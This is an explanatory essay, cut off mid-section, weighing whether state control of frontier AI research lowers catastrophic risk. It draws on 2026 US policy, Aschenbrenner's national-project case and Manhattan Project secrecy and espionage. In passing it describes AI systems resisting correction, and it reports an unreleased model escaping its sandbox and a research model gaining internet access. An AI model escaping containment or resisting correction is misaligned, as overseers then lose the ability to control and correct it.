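# Does government control of AI research reduce or increase catastrophic risk? The evidence from state technology programmes

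## What is government control of AI research, and which catastrophes are at issue?

Government control of AI research is any arrangement in which a state can direct, block or own the work that produces the most capable AI systems. It ranges from requiring a company to hold a licence before it releases a model to owning the company outright. Supporters of strong control point to the secrecy and resources a state can command. Opponents answer that state programmes bend to political pressure, hide their mistakes and provoke rivals. Both sides argue largely from history, because no government has openly run a programme to build the most capable AI. Much of their evidence therefore comes from other technologies, including the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs), the Space Shuttle and the Soviet space programme.

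Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the research that produces them. A frontier system from two years ago is ordinary now. In the United States, private companies do this research. Six of them signed a safety accord with the White House in September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia (which mainly makes the chips), OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

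These companies ultimately have to protect a file. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust over weeks or months of training until the model performs well. Training is very expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. They then lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and a government that wants to limit the spread of those weights has only a few chokepoints left.

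### Four routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a national or global scale. Frontier AI could cause such harm in four ways, and government control affects each one differently.

One route to catastrophe is accident or loss of control. An AI system might fail in a role where failure kills people, or it might pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. Neither requires anyone to intend harm. The risk depends on whether the people in charge find faults early and stop work when they find them.

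Theft and misuse both require a human wrongdoer, such as a spy who copies a model's weights or a customer who uses a model to carry out an attack. Cyberattacks are the most immediate concern. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes a shift from skilled people breaking into one target at a time to automated campaigns that can hit thousands of systems at once.

A state could start a war by striking first if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Even without war, race dynamics (the incentive to cut safety work to stay ahead of a competitor) make accidents more likely on both sides.

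The final route is a lasting seizure of power, in which a government, a company or a small group uses AI to take control of a country and then cannot be removed. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey. Machines that did those jobs would remove a check on rulers that did not depend on a constitution.

A single measure can reduce some of these risks and increase others. Suppose a government moves a company's research onto a guarded military site. Theft becomes harder, but a rival government now sees a secret weapons programme where it used to see a business, fewer outsiders can notice a fault, and the people who command the site gain control of a valuable technology. Whether control makes the world safer therefore has to be asked separately for each of the four risks.

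### The ladder of control

Governments already use every form of control that people propose for AI, though mostly on other industries. The list below orders these forms roughly by how much they let a state do.

1. Reporting duties. The company makes its own decisions but must tell the state about them. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California's 2025 law obliges the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
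2. Licensing. The company may not begin without permission. Nobody in the United States may run a nuclear power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
3. Power to block a release. The company builds what it likes, and the state can keep the product off the market. The American government did this to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.
4. Compelled production. The state orders a company to make something. In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order General Motors to build ventilators.
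5. Government shareholding. The state buys or takes part of the company. The American government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.
6. A centralised project. One government-led programme replaces the competing companies within a country or an alliance. The Manhattan Project is the model that everyone has in mind.
7. Full ownership, or nationalisation. The state takes over both the ownership and the management of the companies. Britain nationalised the aero-engine business of Rolls-Royce in 1971, when the firm went bankrupt, and kept it until 1987.

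The order is only rough because owning a stake in a company does not always give a government more control over it. The US government took its Intel shares without a seat on the board, so it has less say over Intel's daily work than a nuclear regulator has over a power station it does not own.

No American AI company has come close to the strongest forms of government control. The closest thing to a centralised project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to build a platform that gathers the nation's scientific data in one place, and it invites companies and universities to take part, according to Fortune (2025). It does not replace the companies, which still compete with one another.

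Requiring a licence to publish model weights could raise a legal problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether courts would treat weights as speech. If they did, a licence to publish weights would be much like a licence to publish a book. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide.

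### An early version of the dispute

People were arguing about these choices long before there was anything to control. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked the views of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at this small non-profit on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for people. The institute expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". It also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get safety right.

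Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, thought this was naive about who would be in charge. He expected that individual researchers might have the ideas, but rich organisations would own the machines and build in their own aims, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He did not trust the state as such, so his remedy was a public movement strong enough to force elected governments to regulate, with an agency to monitor the work and enforce the rules.

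Yudkowsky replied by challenging supporters of AI regulation to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had yet done so.

Three days later Hibbard proposed a rule, while admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement. The rule, as given in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), would apply to any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second, for which he guessed 10^15. Such a machine must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning what it is rewarded for producing. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

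He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs, outside review by the national academies, and enough money to draw talented people away from illegal work. The state would restrict sales of powerful chips, or have manufacturers build in a mechanism that shut the chips down if someone linked too many without an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers. Treaties would set up inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The looser version would keep these controls but also let private projects apply for licences, with inspectors inside the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

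Hibbard's ideas for enforcement have aged well. Chip controls, inspection of large computing sites and a nuclear-style agency are all still live proposals. His rule itself has not held up, and Yudkowsky later objected that a powerful enough machine could satisfy it by covering the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's figures are also out of date. He thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for a chip on open sale, but many phones now exceed that, and a single Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022 performs about 10^15. A law based on his figures would now cover many ordinary phones. Yudkowsky's test therefore still stands, and it is a good one to put to anyone who calls for control. It asks them to specify the rule and explain what would happen when an actual government tried to apply it.

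### Soft nationalisation

Hibbard's strict version requires a government to take over in a single decision. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the state would more likely gain control gradually, through contracts, export rules, security demands and shareholdings, without full ownership. It called this process soft nationalisation. The group was partly responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just predicted a Manhattan Project for AI.

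The argument is that officials care most about certain uses of AI, chiefly cyberattack, weapons and anything that might help China, and can control those uses without running a chatbot business. Taking over the companies would be much harder, because several frontier laboratories are embedded in corporations worth more than a trillion dollars each, whose shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. So officials respond to each new alarm by adding another control: vetting a company's customers, screening its staff, classifying some of its research, capping its largest training runs or buying some of its shares. Once enough of these controls accumulate, there is no clear line between regulation and nationalisation.

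The account is persuasive about how a moderately worried government would behave. A very worried one might act differently, because the obstacles to nationalisation are mostly money, law and ideology, and governments have set all three aside in wartime. Convergence Analysis did allow for full nationalisation as a last resort.

### The United States in 2026

Much of what the Trump administration did in 2026 fits the prediction. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Contracts like these give the government leverage over the companies, and the department and Anthropic have gone to court over how much leverage it has.

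An executive order of 2 June then directed federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* reports that companies would share new models for up to 30 days before wider release. Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, R&D World reports, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks telephoned to argue that the order's 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

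The June order expressly creates no compulsory licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, it could not lawfully have created one, because a president needs a statute to do so and the order invokes none.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The controls formally targeted foreign use, and the Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners", but Americans lost access to Fable as well. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group vetted by the government. The company added that this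 should not become the norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Critics with quite different politics drew the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto system of involuntary licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary in name only. They seem right about the effect, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days has a strong reason to volunteer. By the Center's account, the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October Conner still could not determine which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. That secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to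 judge whether the reviews lower any of the four risks.

Shareholding has also come up, but only in discussion. According to R&D World, Trump told reporters in June that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake.

Since the summer, policy has moved partly in the other direction. In July officials were considering an independent body to vet models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. A draft order to create the AI equivalent soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the six companies instead agreed on a voluntary accord that includes independent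 audits, and Trump said he planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On 4 October Trump created a 120-day task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (He has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nobody in that chain is independent of the president. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body and then to consider whether the government needed stronger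 powers to back it. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he warned that no one would trust the companies if they alone defined safety.

By late October the task force was still working out how the government should deal with developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This reporting duty, the mildest form of control, was proposed four months after the government had pulled two models off the market. Convergence Analysis expected control to escalate as the technology advanced, but so far it has increased sharply and then partly eased.

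### China

China's government has more formal power over what its companies release. Since August 2023 a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market group that cites China as a warning, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. The state also gains disproportionate influence through small shareholdings. In 2021 a government-backed investor took 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got a board seat. Yet the leading Chinese developers are still companies that compete with one another. The 2023 rules also deal far more with political content than with accidents or theft, which shows that a state can have a great deal of control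 over AI and use most of it for purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk.

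## Why do some people think only a government can develop advanced AI safely?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a Manhattan Project for AI, thinks competition will stop companies from slowing down when they most need to, and that only a state can change this. He made this argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. AI is an exception for him, as he believes in the American private sector and would almost never want the state to run an industry.

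### Aschenbrenner's argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could do almost any intellectual job that a person can, including AI research. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to follow within a few years, because he thought a developer with AGI could run a hundred million copies of it as researchers and make a decade's progress in a year. He called that year the intelligence explosion.

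Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so no government would leave the technology to a start-up once officials understood it. He compares doing so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects Washington to be in charge by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone prefers.

His case about safety starts with a decision that a developer will face during the explosion. Test results suggest that the next model might go badly wrong, but they are ambiguous, and the developer has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months to find out. A company that waits may be overtaken by a competitor, which may be less careful. Each company therefore has a reason to carry on, even if the executives at all of them sincerely want to stop.

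A state could remove that pressure by merging the companies. A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it could "spend some of our lead" on safety by letting foreign rivals catch up part of the way while its researchers worked on the problem. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could do the same, because safety standards take years to pass through a bureaucracy and he expects the facts to change every week.

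Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* rests partly on resources. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project to use every chip it can find. He also argues that only a state could keep foreign spies out, and that no chief executive should control what would amount to a weapon.

None of this requires full public ownership. Aschenbrenner expects a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture that AI laboratories and cloud companies enter more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

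He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent. But he is comparing governments with companies in a race, so his argument can hold despite considerable evidence that governments are clumsy, as long as the companies would do worse.

A merger could also give developers only limited extra time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Merging the American companies would end the race between them, but the project would still be competing with China and could wait a year at most before it lost its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development,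 which probably requires an agreement with China. If so, a national project would still leave the harder task of reaching that agreement.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes this forecast. It points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments have mostly remained customers for them, because nationalisation is costly and they could keep their secrets and technological edge without it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Electricity, however, spread over decades and gave no country a decisive military advantage. The more suddenly AI becomes a decisive weapon, the better the precedent of nuclear weapons fits, and no government has ever let a company own a finished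 one.

### From safety project to race

A year before Aschenbrenner, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation proposed a more cautious version in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel the leading companies to join a public-private venture and sort their research into three tiers. Work on ordinary products would continue as before. Companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights private. The most dangerous training runs could take place only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

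Hammond wanted the state to build models well beyond what the market would pay for, so that researchers could study their failures years before companies sold anything similar. Building such models could itself create a hostile system, but he accepted that risk because he thought it better to encounter one under controlled conditions than anywhere else.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, made a Manhattan-style programme its top recommendation. The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability" (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the country would be able to slow down, but the commission did not mention slowing down in that sentence. This is a reason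 for caution about the whole proposal, because people who design a project for safety cannot control what politicians will want from it.

### The case from the left

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants public ownership for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he argued that a few oligarchs should not control a technology that their own staff describe as a possible cause of human extinction. Some readers thought he was calling for a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

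Ackerman had examined the law a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, and found less support for expropriation than he wanted. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first when national security requires the goods. It no longer lets the president take property, because Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Ackerman therefore proposed waiting until the AI companies needed a bailout, then using the government's leverage to set contract prices just short of confiscation. The Constitution would also make outright confiscation harder, since it requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

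In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders also consider what should happen after a crash. They would split each failed company in two. The researchers would work in institutions like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities, regulated like water or electricity. Without investors to impress, the new agencies could stop training rival models at ever larger scales and choose their training runs by cost and public benefit. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

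A crash would make the purchase more affordable, which matters when investors have talked of trillion-dollar valuations. But it would not end the race, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be private. Schneier and Sanders would also put the nationalised researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied leave. Many of the best would presumably go to the remaining companies, and the government's two laboratories might fall behind the frontier within a year.

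Schneier, Sanders and Ackerman also disagree with Aschenbrenner about what AI is. Schneier and Sanders call artificial general intelligence a fanciful goal, and Ackerman is unsure whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. All three make proposals about who owns AI and who profits from it, but they say much less about how a public laboratory would find a dangerous fault that a private one had missed.

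### Does a state have more to spend?

When Hammond wrote in 2023, the government's financial advantage looked overwhelming. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in current dollars.

In July 2025, Berg and Ho of the research group Epoch AI asked how large a training run a national project could manage. They measured spending on past national projects as a share of GDP, which gives much larger present-day figures than adjusting for inflation. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's funding reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion, at the peak of the Apollo programme.

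They then converted money into computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In their scenario, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and each year's chips give 30% more computation per dollar. Running all those chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed would yield about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. As a check, they also projected how many AI chips the United States would own without the project. They estimated the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre chip, which would yield about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

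Their main estimate falls between the two, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already concluded that training runs as large as a national project's would probably be possible by 2030 without one, and that electricity would be the first constraint. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would reach that size about two years sooner. About one of those years would come from pooling existing chips alone, which would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power.

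Private spending has since passed both historical benchmarks. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

| Programme | Annual spending | Share of 2025 US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to the 2025 economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
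| Apollo at its peak, scaled to the 2025 economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plans for 2026 | about $740 billion | about 2.4% |

The comparison favours the companies because their capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and servers for ordinary cloud storage. Some of the money also goes abroad, and many of the AI chips are used to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. But even if only half of the total went on AI, that half would still be three times the Manhattan figure and one and a half times the Apollo figure.

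In an emergency, the government could probably outspend the AI companies. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks when Covid arrived in 2020, and the same share today would be over $3 trillion. But factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, and the companies are already buying them, so a large part of any new public money would go on outbidding the companies.

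The state could add legal power. It could order the companies to pool their computers. It could also speed up the supply of electricity, which Berg and Ho treat as the hardest part to hurry. The training run they describe would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7, and a power station above 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. They think a project could manage by concentrating gas plants already planned for 2027, at a cost of about $8 billion, and using the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. They also assume that the act would let the government requisition existing plants. That seems doubtful because the power to requisition lapsed in 1953, but priority for the project's orders would still help a lot.

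All of these powers make AI development faster. They make it safer only if the project uses the time it gains to slow down later, so the argument from resources depends on the argument about incentives.

### Did the companies slow down in 2026?

Aschenbrenner wrote before any leading company had stopped frontier training over safety. OpenAI has now done so twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a pause in some of its training, which lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test a system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and early evidence that its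 forthcoming model Astra might be capable of cyberattacks classed as critical under the company's own rules.

OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Around the same time, the company shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

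Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted it to do so. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, and he called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other developers' work are continuing in the meantime.

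So companies can slow down, contrary to the bluntest version of Aschenbrenner's premise. But they stopped for weeks, while his example called for months, and both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had already gone wrong. Anthropic's delay supports him more strongly, because it was a real sacrifice for the company and yet, in the modelling, changed the date of the danger by at most a few days.

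The companies' promises have also weakened under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

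Some employees had already left over the same concern. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, stayed even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman calls that nihilism. A kinder explanation is that someone who expects competitors to build the technology anyway may think it safer to stay and influence how it happens. As Aschenbrenner argues, people in that position cannot stop the race by behaving well.

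AI companies themselves now want to slow down together. In September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei's November essay proposes legislation. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) identifies five principles in it, including outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

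A law like that would address the same incentive that a merger would. If every American company has to stop at the same point, none of them falls behind the others by stopping. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a rule that binds all the companies, but does not show that the state has to own or merge them.

Aschenbrenner objected that regulation moves too slowly. The Commerce Department's withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 counts against that, since officials acted under existing law. But removing a product from sale is fairly easy, whereas stopping a training run at the right moment requires people inside the company who understand the test results and have the authority to act on them. The American government has no such arrangement with any AI developer.

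### Governments start late

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for relying on a state to act in time. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, to warn that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee gave Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, $6,000 for his experiments (about $135,000 today), but only after months of waiting.

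In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their findings to Washington, where Briggs locked the papers in his safe. The full-scale American effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. Szilard thought the authorities' slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. Once the government committed itself, it tested a bomb within four years.

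Aschenbrenner himself describes the slow start of the American bomb project, and he expects AI to follow the same course, with long neglect and then a sudden, clumsy mobilisation. He concludes that the government should start early. His critics can argue that nobody else in America was building a bomb in 1940, so the committee's slowness delayed the bomb, whereas AI companies carry on whether or not officials are paying attention. A government that was two years late would take over after the companies had already made the dangerous decisions and trained the systems.

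Even supporters of a national AI project expect it to be hard. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which treats the security of AI laboratories as a national emergency, warns that such a project "wouldn't be easy" to set up or secure.

### The Genesis Mission

The order launching the Trump administration's Genesis Mission calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*), but the programme is much more modest. Its platform is to give scientists federal data, supercomputers, AI agents that can help run experiments, and models trained for particular fields. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade.

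The money has gone to projects that use AI for basic and applied research. The Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects in July 2026, of which universities lead 168 and companies lead 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million programme to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*). Twelve more awards in October, worth $159 million, went to work such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and calculating how fundamental particles behave (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The White House has announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). That is less than 1% of what the four technology companies planned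 to spend in 2026 alone.

The mission also relies on the companies that a centralised project would replace. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The order does not pool the companies' chips or give officials any say over when a company trains or releases a model. It requires cybersecurity and user vetting but has no provision for testing whether an AI system might escape human control.

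## Does secrecy make dangerous research safer?

The Genesis Mission requires cybersecurity and user vetting, which protect against theft. Supporters of a national AI project expect a state to be much better than a company at preventing theft. But rules that keep a discovery from spies also keep it from colleagues, other laboratories and the public. This does little harm when the discovery is a way to make a weapon more powerful, but it can lead to deaths when the discovery is that equipment is dangerous to the people using it.

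### How well did the atomic secrets keep?

All five major powers in the Second World War worked on an atomic bomb, so historians can compare how each handled its secrets. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), found a mixed record.

Leo Szilard was the first person to try secrecy. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. He told few people, and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. After a German chemist discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, several other physicists saw the same possibility within weeks. Szilard stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing, but he could not stop Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, whose papers appeared in *Nature* in March and April 1939. A week after the second paper, German officials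 held a secret meeting on the subject, and their war office started a project immediately afterwards. Szilard's plan could work only if everyone who could make the discovery kept quiet, so one team's refusal defeated it.

Szilard had more success with graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, and when Fermi found that graphite would work, Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and they never found the mistake. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed, so secrecy alone does not explain why the mistake went uncorrected.

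Sometimes the secrecy itself gave information away. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project, partly to make clear what scientists could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of gas that absorbs neutrons and can stall a reactor. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

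Espionage did far more damage. By one Soviet estimate, spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the British programme in 1941 and moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He gave the Soviet Union detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the same bomb to Soviet agents in October 1944. Recruiters rarely offered the scientists money and instead appealed to the good of the world, which worked better.

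The physicist Richard Feynman's memoir *Los Alamos From Below* describes security at the laboratory that was strict in some places and weak in others. Censors sent back one of his letters because a decimal fraction in it looked like a code, but the documents on the bomb were kept in wooden cabinets with padlocks he could pick. After the war he opened nine cabinets full of atomic secrets by guessing that their owner had used the digits of the mathematical constant e as the combination. Fuchs, who once lent Feynman his car, had been using it to take secrets to Santa Fe.

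Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first atomic bomb. The higher figure depends mainly on what spies revealed about plutonium. Soviet physicists learned from them in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. Otherwise they might not have found out until August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, so perfect American security might have stretched that lead to five or six years.

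The American lead lasted partly because a stolen design was only a small part of what it took to build a bomb. By Ord's figures, scientific work made up about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while separating uranium took about 60%. Spies could copy the science, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories. AI is much more exposed to theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and needs only enough chips to run the model.

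Ord thinks that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have almost no time to make it safe. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside development. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a national project so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety.

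The estimate rests heavily on Soviet spying. The other wartime powers seem to have achieved little by spying, and the Soviet Union could recruit communist sympathisers in Western universities. Ord partly accepts this objection but still guesses that spying will remain very effective. His range is also too wide to plan around. American companies lead China by a year at most, so a leak after two years would hardly matter, while a leak after two months could wipe out most of their lead.

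### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's main defence against spies was compartmentalisation, which means giving workers only the information their own tasks require. It was strict at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist there, recalled that staff could call uranium only by its codename, "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

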